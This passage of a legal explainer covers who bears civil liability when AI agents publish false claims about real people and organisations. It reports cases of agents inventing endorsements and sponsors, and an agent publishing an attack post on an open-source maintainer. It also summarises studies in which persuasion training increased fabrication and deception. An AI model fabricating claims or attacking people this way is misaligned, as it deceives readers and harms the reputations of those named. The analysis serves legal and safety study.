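# Liability for false public claims that AI agents make about real people and organisations

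## What an AI agent is and who could answer for its words

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account or a website, that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Businesses use agents to look for customers, answer enquiries and publish posts. Some agents have sent strangers messages containing false statements about real people and organisations, including endorsements that nobody had given. An organisation named in such a message may want it withdrawn, and a reader who believed it may want compensation. Civil liability law settles such demands between private parties. Since an agent is not a legal person and has no money, the demand has to go to one of the people or firms behind it, and there are usually several.

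Researchers define "agent" in different ways. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires that a system keep information from one interaction to the next, make plans with several steps, use outside tools and act without step-by-step approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sets practical thresholds instead of choosing a definition. Among other requirements, a product must be able to reliably make three tool calls on its own from a general instruction. It must also be able to change things on a computer as well as converse, and this ability to change things matters most for liability.

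A simple chatbot only answers. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, an article on tort law, compares a person who asks a model to draft an email with a person who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The first person reads the draft and decides whether to send it. The second may find that the agent has already compared the airlines, entered the card details and paid. A chatbot's false answer about a company can still do harm, because the user has read it, but it spreads only if the user passes it on. The user is therefore the obvious person to hold responsible for what happens next. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a contract that contains errors, and predicts that courts would hold the user liable and not the developer. An agent, however, may act on its output before anyone has read it.

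The same product can be both a chatbot and an agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts on websites from a single chat window, so a user may not realise which requests will have consequences outside the chat.

### How an invented sentence reaches a reader

Suppose a small company sells appointment software to dental clinics. The owner sets up an agent, gives it an email account and access to the company's website, and types, "Find us new customers." The agent emails Firm X, a well-known maker of dental equipment, to propose working together. Firm X politely declines. Two days later, the agent emails a clinic and writes, "Firm X is our partner."

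Nobody instructed the agent to make that claim. It is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. It is also a relationship claim, meaning a claim that a real person or organisation has endorsed, sponsored, adopted or partnered with something.

The language model wrote the email, but other software sent it. A model produces text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its fields. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software reads the request, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or something else stops it. In an email tool, the fields would be the recipient, the subject and the body, and "Firm X is our partner"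 would be part of the body. Software can easily reject a tool call that lacks a recipient, but it has no comparable way to detect that the body is untrue unless somebody builds a separate check.

At each step, the model depends on the information the software gives it. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a public experiment, running since April 2025, in which a group of agents pursue shared goals with their own computers and Gmail accounts. Each prompt contains a description of the agent's situation and tools, then the agent's own notes, which serve as its memory, and then the most recent events. In OpenClaw, a widely used open-source program for running agents, memory consists of ordinary text files, and the main one loads at the start of every session. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that "there is no hidden state", so anything not saved to a file is lost.

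An agent's memory can turn a polite refusal into a partnership. After every 40 actions, the AI Village software prompts an agent to write down what it wants to keep, and the agent has to shorten its notes when they grow too long. It might first record Firm X's answer as "good wishes, but no", then shorten this to "warm reply from Firm X", and in the next session treat the firm as a business contact. Emails may be wrong even when the notes record a refusal accurately. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes an AI Village agent whose notes recorded both a charity's refusal and another agent's claim that the charity had validated their work, and the emails repeated the claim. Once such an error is in the notes, the agent can repeat it in emails to one clinic after another.

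The owner could add "Never claim a partnership without written confirmation" to the same file. That may help, but OpenClaw's documentation warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and directs anyone who needs a firm limit to the program's approval settings and other controls. An approval gate works outside the model's text and stops the agent until a person or a check lets it continue. The organisers of the AI Village installed one for unsolicited messages to real people after seeing that agents often overestimated how much their messages would help the recipients.

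Staufer and colleagues found that some commercial browser agents ask for confirmation only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, so they might not ask before sending a claim about Firm X. They also found six business products whose agents can start work when an email arrives and finish it with no person involved. The clinic also might not know that software wrote to it, since 21 of the 30 products studied had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

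### The parties behind the sentence

The owner of the appointment company is the deployer, the person or firm that sets an agent up, gives it a goal and accounts, and runs it. The deployer relies on one or more developers. One company trained the model, and a different company or a group of volunteers may have written the agent software, which assembles the prompt, offers the tools and determines when a person must approve something. This split is common because most products in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which only a few companies make. A platform is a service that stores or carries the text, such as an email provider, a web host or a social network.

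Firm X is the named third party, a real organisation that the agent makes a claim about and that has no part in running the agent. The clinic becomes a relying party if it believes the claim and acts on it, for example by signing a two-year contract because it trusts Firm X's judgement.

Actual arrangements can be more complicated. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that a research group ran on OpenClaw's open-source code, started with a separate launcher program and hosted on machines rented from the cloud company Fly.io. That makes four parties, not counting whoever trained the model. A single firm can also fill several of these roles, as when an AI company runs its own agent on its own model.

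Responsibility is hard to assign because knowledge and control are split among different parties. Staufer and colleagues describe this problem in HubSpot's agent builder, a product that lets businesses assemble their own agents. The supplier cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. In the example, the model's developer has probably never heard of the appointment company and does not know who its partners are. The email provider that transmits the message doesn't know either. The owner knows there is no partnership but did not see the email. Firm X also knows there is no partnership but may be the last to find out about the email. The owner could have caught the error most easily, by reading one line, which is a fair reason to start with the deployer. But the owner can reply that the developers sold a product that sends unread email and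 invents things, so the question of responsibility remains open.

### Claimants, defendants and fault

In a civil case, the claimant (in American courts, the plaintiff) asks a court for a remedy against the defendant. The usual remedy is damages, which is money to make up for the harm. A claimant may also want an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as taking a false statement off a website. An injunction may be worth more to Firm X, because the firm could struggle to prove that one email cost it anything.

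The agent can't be the defendant. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) observes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, everywhere treats AI systems as objects and assigns responsibility for a chatbot's "speech" to its manufacturer or its user. The law firm Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes the lawyer's job as finding the person or company in the chain that should bear responsibility. In most AI disputes, lawyers start with the contracts, in which developers and deployers have often agreed who carries which risk. Firm X has no contract with any of them, so its claim has to rest on tort or on a statute.

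Most such claims require fault, meaning that the defendant was careless, knew the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true. The law of negligence covers carelessness. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a claimant in negligence under English law must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm and loss that result from the breach. The harm must also have been foreseeable, which is an obstacle, according to the paper, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt and its user cannot predict them all.

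How big an obstacle this is depends on how narrowly one describes the event. No owner could have predicted those five words about Firm X in an email to that clinic. It is much easier to foresee that an agent told to win customers might make up a business relationship, and each published incident makes it easier still. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, leans towards the broader description. Its non-binding legal statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, finds it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously. The statement makes an exception where "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Yao grants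 that foreseeing the general kind of failure can establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but objects that this leaves the harder problem of dividing the blame between several parties.

Strict liability needs no proof of fault. Its best-known form makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries the product causes. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, this form in England covers death, personal injury and damage to private property, so it probably matters only for AI inside physical goods. It would not cover a lost contract or a damaged reputation.

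Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, typically employer and employee, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Whether it could apply to AI agents varies by country. The taskforce rejects the idea for England because an AI tool is not a person. For the United States, the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) considers it plausible that courts could extend the doctrine to agents acting for their designers or users. The answer can also vary between branches of law within a country. The British consumer regulator's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, tells businesses that they are as responsible for an agent as for an employee, even if another company built it. However, that guidance concerns a business's dealings with its customers, and Firm X is not a customer.

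Legislation has filled few of these gaps. California's AB 316, as Yao explains, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system's autonomy is by itself a defence, but does not set rules for sharing liability. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems in detail but, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026), does not cover liability between private parties. If people in London, Berlin and Los Angeles read the same post on the company's website, it could raise a different legal question in each city.

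### Three laws for one sentence

The false claim "Firm X is our partner" can wrong different people in different ways. Defamation law protects reputation, so Firm X could sue if the supposed partnership made others think less of it, perhaps because the appointment software is notorious for losing patients' records. The law of false association and false advertising protects names and markets. Firm X could use it to object to its name being used to sell someone else's product, and the deployer's competitors may also have a claim. Misrepresentation law protects people who rely on a false statement, such as the clinic that signed for two years and lost money on software it would otherwise have turned down.

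The taskforce's statement covers defamation and misrepresentation but, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, leaves out intellectual property and the economic torts. Much of English law's protection for business names comes from those two areas. The omission matters for false claims of partnership, because they more often exploit an organisation's good reputation than damage it.

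## Documented cases of agents making false claims about real people and organisations

The email about Firm X is invented, but agents have sent very similar messages to real charities. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to trace what information the agent had, what it wrote and who might have read it. They are more useful for seeing how a false claim starts and grows than for estimating how often this happens. At least three of the four agents were running as experiments, and people watched them closely or investigated them afterwards, whereas a business whose agent invents a partner has good reason to keep quiet about it.

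### The AI Village emails about Heifer International

In 2025 the organisers of the AI Village asked their agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits, then began emailing charities to promote it, together with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 4.5. For a separate goal, the same agents wrote to games journalists about a puzzle game. Tekofsky puts the total at about 300 attempted emails in two weeks and found that most contained factual errors or invented details. The agents had also made up most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached a person.

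One development charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives replied separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Sonnet 4.5, and both declined. Opus treated its reply as a refusal. In its reasoning, Sonnet wrote that Heifer had "politely declined" but added that the reply "shows they read and reviewed our tool". The reply did not show this, because Heifer had said only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex, and a charity can turn down a stranger's software without opening it.

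Sonnet 4.5 then reported to the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. The other agents adopted the phrase, and the claim grew from one email to the next:

- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable". It told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how quickly the pages loaded, although the agent that had run this test was OpenAI's o3. In a further email, the tester was Heifer's Senior Director.
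- Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and invented one or two more charities that were about to start using it.
- Sonnet 3.7, which had seemed the most truthful agent in the Village until then, made much the same adoption claim. It added that Heifer had "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs".
- Opus 4.1 began by combining its own refusal with Sonnet's "social proof". Some tens of emails later, it was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

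Most of these steps are small. "Valuable" is a little stronger than "validated", and a charity that values a tool might well adopt it. The loading-speed claim is partly true, since somebody did run the test. But the remark about addiction recovery has no visible origin, so gradual exaggeration can't explain every claim.

Opus 4.1's notes contained both the refusal and the claim of validation, so it had the correct information each time it wrote a false email. Tekofsky searched the agents' reasoning for a stated plan to deceive and found none, in this case or anywhere else in the Village, and suggests "doublethink" as the most obvious explanation.

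Agents made false claims in the puzzle-game emails even though no agent had planted a false story beforehand. Sonnet 4.5 claimed in its first messages to have followed one games channel "for years". The other agents were accurate at first but began making false claims after about five to ten emails. Haiku wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game. Opus wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up in class, and Sonnet 3.7 invented user numbers and testimonials from nonexistent teachers.

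The problem extended beyond one company's models. GPT-5 sent seven emails, which misused Heifer's name in the same way and contained invented endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all of them truthful, and o3 sent none. Tekofsky thinks Gemini may be the most truthful agent in the Village, and that GPT-5 might have made wilder claims if it had written dozens of emails. Seven emails are too few to settle either point. Gemini may have stopped before it began making false claims, since most of the Claude agents were also still accurate at the start of the puzzle-game campaign.

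After these campaigns, the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

### Gaskell and the Guardian

Gaskell, an OpenClaw agent, organised a meetup for OpenClaw users in Manchester on 1 April 2026. The event's website, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), described the evening as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell" and named the agent as host. Entry was free, and the site invited companies to sponsor the event.

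While looking for sponsors, Gaskell reportedly told about two dozen companies that the Guardian was interested in the event. A Guardian reporter was already corresponding with the agent, so Gaskell did not invent the contact. As in Heifer's case, the agent had exchanged real messages with an organisation and then used the organisation's name to win over somebody else.

How false the claim was depends on its wording. "A Guardian journalist has been in touch" would have been accurate, but "The Guardian will be covering the event" would have been an overstatement, because a reporter doesn't commit to coverage by asking questions. Even the accurate version could mislead a sponsor, who is paying for attention and may take the journalist's interest in an AI organiser as a promise of publicity.

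The website also listed the hotel chain Motel One, the data company Upstash and the consultancy Equal Experts as sponsors. These listings look genuine, since the venue was a Motel One hotel, the programme thanked Upstash for the raffle, and someone from Equal Experts gave a talk. But all of this evidence comes from the website itself, and a visitor would have had to ask Upstash to confirm that it had agreed to sponsor the event.

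### Andon Labs' radio stations

Andon Labs tests agents by giving them small businesses to run. In one project, it gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok an internet radio station each, with $20 and the instruction to "develop your own radio personality and turn a profit". According to Shimabukuro (2026), an article written with ChatGPT's assistance and based largely on Andon's own reports, the agents bought music, planned the schedule, searched the web, posted on X and managed the station's money, and they had to find their own sponsors.

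According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Gemini closed the only real deal in that period, selling a startup a month of advertising for $45, while several other deals fell through. Grok invented sponsorship deals with "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors". Of these, only "xAI sponsors" refers to an identifiable organisation, xAI, which developed Grok.

The Decoder's account does not make clear whether listeners heard about the invented deals. This matters because a false entry in an agent's private records harms no one's reputation until other people see or hear it. On Grok's station, the model often failed to separate its internal reasoning from the words meant for broadcast, and mathematical notation went out on air. An invented sponsor in its reasoning could have reached listeners the same way. However, Shimabukuro describes months of broadcasting to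 almost nobody before Andon publicised the stations in May 2026.

A later episode did produce a false claim on air. Once the public could find the stations, some listeners tried to manipulate the agents. One paid Grok a dollar, and Grok treated the payer as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times, according to Shimabukuro's summary of an update that Andon published in July. The sponsor existed and had paid, so the false part was the importance Grok gave them. Grok had earlier repeated one weather message every three minutes for 84 days, which makes the number of mentions less surprising. By the date of the update, people had spent about 2,400 hours listening to Grok's station. Andon later paused the station because its output had deteriorated badly.

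All four stations had the same instruction and tools, but GPT's broadcasts were restrained throughout the first six months, and Andon cited them as an example of AI radio in which nothing goes wrong. An instruction to make money evidently does not lead every model to invent sponsors.

### MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh

The fourth agent, MJ Rathbun, also ran on OpenClaw. It looked for problems in open-source scientific software and offered corrections to the people who maintain it. In February 2026, it proposed a change to make matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, run faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change.

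On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, presented as "the Scott Shambaugh story", and then linked to it in a comment on the public discussion of the code change. Willison (2026), a blog that covered the dispute the next day, reproduces the comment, which accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping behavior" and ended, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." A second post dated 11 February, MJ Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), attributed the rejection to someone feeling "threatened by AI" and protecting their ego. It also listed next steps, including watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", considering an appeal to the other maintainers, and recording future incidents.

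Shambaugh's series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the agent's stated lessons from the episode. One was that "research is weaponizable", because a contributor's history can be used to show hypocrisy. The agent had searched Shambaugh's past work for material. The agent's posts contained obvious factual hallucinations, according to Shambaugh, but much of the attack consisted of claims about motives, which a reader can't check against any record. Shambaugh expected a human reader to be confused at first and then look up the original discussion, but worried more about other software, such as a chatbot that a future employer might ask about a job applicant.

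The story spread widely after it reached the discussion site Hacker News, and one news outlet attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh in its coverage. The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online. The agent also kept submitting code to other projects and writing about it.

#### What the deployer had told it

The deployer eventually came forward anonymously and explained the setup in a statement that The Shamblog reproduces. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The deployer switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Its main job was to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The deployer had also told it to set up a public website and write blog posts often, "so I could just read what it was doing" without getting messages.

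The deployer supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the deployer usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent passed on the negative reactions to its attack, the deployer wrote, "you should act more professional". The deployer denies having ordered the attack or read it before publication. The deployer's statement also contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which in context looks like a typing error for "did not", but a claimant's lawyer would ask about it.

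OpenClaw agents also read a file called SOUL.md, which describes the character they should adopt. MJ Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let people "bully or intimidate" it, and to support free speech. The agent was not to be "an asshole" or to leak private information, but "everything else is fair game". The file contained no instruction to check statements about other people before publishing them. Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly because it is so tame, with none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get a model past its safety training.

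The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the deployer did not explain why. Shambaugh then asked the deployer to shut it down, and the agent's account on GitHub, which hosts the code, became inactive.

#### Who wrote the attack?

Shambaugh sees a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, review or approval. In that case, Shambaugh says, the deployer may have written a combative character file, or the agent may have made the file more combative itself, since the file's instructions encourage the agent to update it. The deployer says they don't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. Shambaugh sees a 20 per cent chance that the deployer ordered the attack or approved it as it happened, and a 5 per cent chance that a person pretending to be an agent wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat.

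The best evidence against a human author is the timing. Shambaugh used GitHub's records to reconstruct a continuous 59-hour stretch, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, in which the account was active at regular intervals day and night. He places the attack eight hours into that stretch. Two researched posts of about 1,000 words also appeared too close together for someone to have written them by hand. The writing differs from the deployer's too, even in the kind of apostrophe used. However, Shambaugh also mentions a Tsinghua University study which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

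The timing evidence is little help in working out whether the deployer gave an order, because a single message would have been enough and would have left no trace on GitHub. The evidence on that question is mostly the deployer's word. In the deployer's favour, the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the deployer wanted to cause trouble. In its GitHub comments, the agent also dated the deployer's guidance to after the incident, but it confused itself with the deployer in the same comments, and Shambaugh puts little weight on them. The deployer could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours, is anonymous, and has released no logs. The 75 per cent figure is a careful estimate by the person who was attacked, but a court would want the logs.

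### Where the false statements come from

The simplest cause is guessing. A language model writes by producing a likely continuation of the text so far. Promotional emails tend to mention satisfied customers and growing numbers, so a sentence about customers is likely even when the product has none. In Tekofsky's example from the puzzle game, Sonnet 3.7's reasoning before it wrote its invented user numbers contained only the words "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which describes what such an email usually includes. The agent had no metrics, so it made some up. Grok's crypto sponsors may have the same origin, since a commercial radio station normally has sponsors.

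An agent that records a guess in its notes can later treat it as fact. In the AI Village, o3 had trouble opening a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password as placeholders. Tekofsky suspected that o3 would lose track of which details were made up after shortening its notes a few times, looked for this pattern in all the agents, and found that it was a habit only of o3's. When the agents had to build personal websites, o3 invented a human called Alex Doe as the subject of its site. The placeholders were often unusually plausible, so neither the agent nor a person skimming the notes would recognise them as fake.

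Other agents spread errors too. Sonnet 4.5 announced in the group chat that Heifer had validated the tool, and nothing in the message showed the other agents that this was an inference from a rejection letter. A human team might have asked to see the letter. Outsiders can plant claims in a similar way, as the listener with one dollar did. If Shambaugh's theory about the character file is right, an agent can also carry an attitude from one session to the next, as it can a false claim, because a line such as "Don't stand down" loads at the start of each session, whoever wrote it.

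But copying is only part of the explanation. The puzzle-game emails contained errors even though there was no false story to copy, and Opus 4.1 had the truth about Heifer in its notes. In every case, the agent was trying to persuade somebody. The Claude agents were trying to interest charities and journalists, Gaskell and Grok needed sponsors, and MJ Rathbun was trying to get its code accepted. Nearly all the errors favoured the agent's goal, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have worked against it. No email, for example, overstated how much Heifer had disliked the tool.

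### Experiments on rewarding persuasion

Several research groups have trained or instructed models to persuade and counted the models' false statements. Unlike incidents, these experiments can show what an agent would have written with a different goal.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronics. They used 1,024 Amazon product descriptions for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model wrote two sales pitches for each product, and GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who each chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Finally, GPT-4o compared the pitches with the product descriptions and flagged misrepresentations, and human raters checked the accuracy of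 this method.

| Model and training | Pitches containing a misrepresentation | Contests won against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 0.91% | – |
| Qwen, trained on winning pitches | 1.43% | 50.08% |
| Qwen, trained on winning pitches and comments | 1.27% | 50.52% |
| Llama, untrained | 2.28% | – |
| Llama, trained on winning pitches | 2.41% | 56.26% |
| Llama, trained on winning pitches and comments | 2.60% | 55.93% |

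Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the product description for a watch case did not include the case's material. The untrained model left the material out, but the model trained with comments wrote that it was soft, flexible silicone. Like the Village's imaginary teachers, the silicone was a guess, a plausible detail of the kind a pitch usually includes.

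Qwen's largest relative increase in misleading pitches is 57 per cent, but that amounts to only about five more in every thousand. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the experiment. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7 per cent rise in misrepresentation, while the one with the 14 per cent rise gained 5.9 points. El and Zou present dishonesty as something that comes with success, but Qwen misrepresented products much more often after training and sold hardly any better.

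The results for social media posts were even more uneven. Training for engagement using audience comments raised the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, but lowered Llama's from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Across these experiments, rewarding approval usually increased falsehoods, but not always.

A newer paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. It used records of 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and tried to convince a juror, played by a larger model, over three rounds of argument. The prosecutor was allowed to use only a fixed list of evidence, so any other evidence it cited counted as a fabrication. During training, the prosecutor model's reward depended almost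 entirely on how far the juror moved towards a conviction.

When facing a sceptical juror, the prosecutor fabricated about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. It also became far more convincing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smaller of the two main models raised the juror's belief in guilt by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 after. The models also fabricated more in tasks they had not been trained on, including one in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house. The prosecutor fabricated most with sceptical jurors, and by the end of training nearly every argument to them contained false information, compared with 73 per cent of arguments to neutral jurors. If this holds outside the courtroom game, a sales agent that customers keep refusing is a particular risk.

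One likely reason this effect is so much bigger than El and Zou's is that the prosecutor was rewarded directly for changing the juror's mind over several rounds, whereas El and Zou's models learned from pitches that had won a single comparison. The studies also counted falsehoods differently, since a sales pitch with three false details counts once in the table above, while three fabrications in one trial count as three. Both studies used small models and simulated audiences, and in the Old Bailey experiment the same model acted as the juror and identified the fabrications. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. El and Zou did test their Llama model on people, who preferred the trained model's descriptions in 520 of 925 cases.

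Most deployers, like the owner of the appointment company, give models instructions rather than train them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) covers a closer case, in which models discussed books with shoppers and had instructions to promote the sponsored ones. The models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, and they gave the other books more warnings and caveats. Outright fabrication was only 3 points more common for sponsored books. When the models had to include sponsored books without persuading anyone, the differences almost disappeared.

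This seems to conflict with the results from the AI Village, where agents given only an instruction made false claims in most of their emails. The difference may be that the book-selling models had real books to praise, while the Village's agents had a product that almost nobody used and weeks to build on their own errors. The models' age probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The Village's models are now more than a year old, but Wei and colleagues cite a July 2026 test by Andon Labs in which a newer model, Claude Opus 5, used dishonest or otherwise unacceptable tactics to get better prices from suppliers in a simulated vending business.

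#### Does the model know that the claim is false?

Wei and colleagues also tried to find out whether their prosecutor was lying or mistaken. They collected its fabricated claims, showed the model the evidence again, and asked whether each claim was true. In one version, they asked the question on its own. In the other, they returned the model to the point in the trial just before it had made the claim and had the judge require a truthful answer.

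The model sometimes recognised its own fabrication, which suggests that it had used a claim it could tell was unsupported. At other times it accepted the fabrication as real evidence, and it did so more often when it was back in its role as prosecutor and the longer it had trained. Wei and colleagues conclude that fabrication comes from both deception and hallucination. This makes it harder for a court to decide whether anybody knew a statement was false, and the cause would be even harder to establish for a single email sent months earlier.

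Instructions in the prompt had a limited effect. When Wei and colleagues described acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt, the number of unacceptable tactics per trial fell by 6 per cent in one model and 14 per cent in the other, before any training. Training for persuasion soon eliminated the improvement. Some of the model's reasoning referred to the tactics the prompt prohibited, but its argument to the juror still used them. Similarly, Opus 4.1 wrote about Heifer's global rollout even though its notes included Heifer's refusal.

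Penalties during training worked better, cutting unacceptable tactics by more than half. But the models then became only about a quarter more persuasive, a much smaller gain than without penalties. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change their mind. False or distorted evidence was harder to remove. Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise fabricated evidence. The models became almost perfect at this but kept using about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

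## When a false statement is defamatory and whose fault counts

Defamation law protects reputations, so it would treat the untrue things AI agents wrote about Heifer International and Scott Shambaugh very differently. The posts about Shambaugh, a programmer, threatened his reputation by making him look prejudiced and insecure. The emails about Heifer, a charity, did not threaten its reputation because they made it look helpful and up to date.

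American, English and Canadian courts largely agree on what makes a statement defamatory but disagree about fault. The disagreement matters for AI agents because, when no person reads a statement before an agent publishes it, it is hard to say whose knowledge or carelessness a court should examine.

### The elements of a claim

A statement has a defamatory meaning if it would lower the claimant in the eyes of reasonable people. A false accusation of theft does this. An invented endorsement usually doesn't, but it can if endorsing the product would be discreditable. In *Tolley v Fry* (1931), a chocolate company put a well-known amateur golfer in an advertisement without asking him. The House of Lords held that readers could take this to mean that he had accepted money and so betrayed his amateur status. A medical charity whose rules forbid endorsements might argue the same way if an AI agent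 invented one.

The statement must also make a factual claim. "Shambaugh rejected the change without reading it" is either true or false, and the public record of the discussion might show which. "Shambaugh is a coward" is an insult that no record could prove wrong.

The words must refer to the claimant, which is rarely in dispute when an agent names its subject. It is harder to decide when an invented person shares a name with a real one. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper made up a disreputable churchwarden called Artemus Jones, and a real barrister of that name won damages because acquaintances thought the article was about him. The same problem could arise with Alex Doe, whom o3 invented for its website, if the site said something discreditable and readers thought it described a real Alex Doe.

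A statement is published once one person other than its subject reads it, so a single email about Firm X to a dental clinic is enough. An agent that lies about Firm X only to Firm X has not published the lie. The same is true of the many AI Village emails that went to made-up addresses. Whether the company behind an AI system counts as the publisher of its output is a separate question.

Finally, the claimant must have suffered harm, although courts sometimes presume it. Many American states do not require proof of a particular loss when a statement is especially damaging, such as a false accusation of a serious crime. American lawyers call these statements "defamation per se".

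### Fault in the United States, England and Canada

In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech limits defamation claims. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later rulings, a public figure must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. A person can also be a public figure on one topic only, as a commentator on gun rights can be in a dispute about that subject.

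In English and Canadian law, a claimant generally does not have to prove that the publisher was even careless. In *Cassidy v Daily Mirror* (1929), a newspaper printed a photograph of a man with a woman and announced their engagement. The man was already married, and his wife sued because people who knew her would conclude that she had been living with him unmarried. She won, even though nobody at the newspaper knew she existed. The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed this rule in *Grant v Torstar* (2009), and also confirmed that the court presumes the statement false until the defendant proves it true.

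| Claimant | Fault the claimant must prove | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Public figure, United States | Actual malice, by clear and convincing evidence | Depends on the state |
| Private person or firm, United States | Usually at least negligence | Actual injury, unless the claimant also proves actual malice or the matter is of no public concern |
| Anyone, England and Wales | None | Serious harm to reputation, which for a profit-making business means serious financial loss |
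| Anyone, common-law Canada | None | Courts presume it for written statements |

In England and Canada, fault matters in the defences. An English defendant can escape liability by showing that they reasonably believed publishing the statement was in the public interest. A Canadian defendant can do so by showing that the subject was of public interest and that they tried diligently to verify the statement. Both defences suit a newspaper that made enquiries and got something wrong much better than a deployer who never read the post, since it is hard to form a reasonable belief about publishing something one has not seen. The lack of human review therefore tends to hurt the claimant in New York and the defendant in London or Toronto. In an article on libel law for the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal*, Wills warns that small differences between old English and Canadian decisions could have large consequences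 once courts apply those decisions to text from language models.

### False statements that leave a reputation intact

Suppose the agent falsely tells a clinic that Firm X has stopped making dental chairs. Nobody thinks less of a firm for dropping a product, so the statement is not defamatory, but Firm X may lose the sale. Injurious falsehood, which English lawyers call malicious falsehood, covers such statements. It protects economic interests and is harder to prove than defamation. The claimant must generally show that the statement was false, that the defendant made it maliciously, and that it caused financial loss. In American law, malice here usually includes knowledge of falsehood or recklessness. An English statute relaxes the need to prove loss for written statements likely to cause it, but an English claimant who could win in defamation without proving fault would still have to prove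 malice for this claim.

False light is an American privacy claim. It covers publicity that portrays someone falsely in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive, even if it does not damage their reputation. A teacher might bring this claim if an agent published an invented, deeply personal testimonial in the teacher's name. However, some states do not recognise false light, companies generally cannot use it, and an email to one person does not count as publicity. In *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that courts should generally treat false light claims over AI output like defamation claims. If courts do, claimants could not use false light to avoid having to prove fault.

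### Walters v. OpenAI

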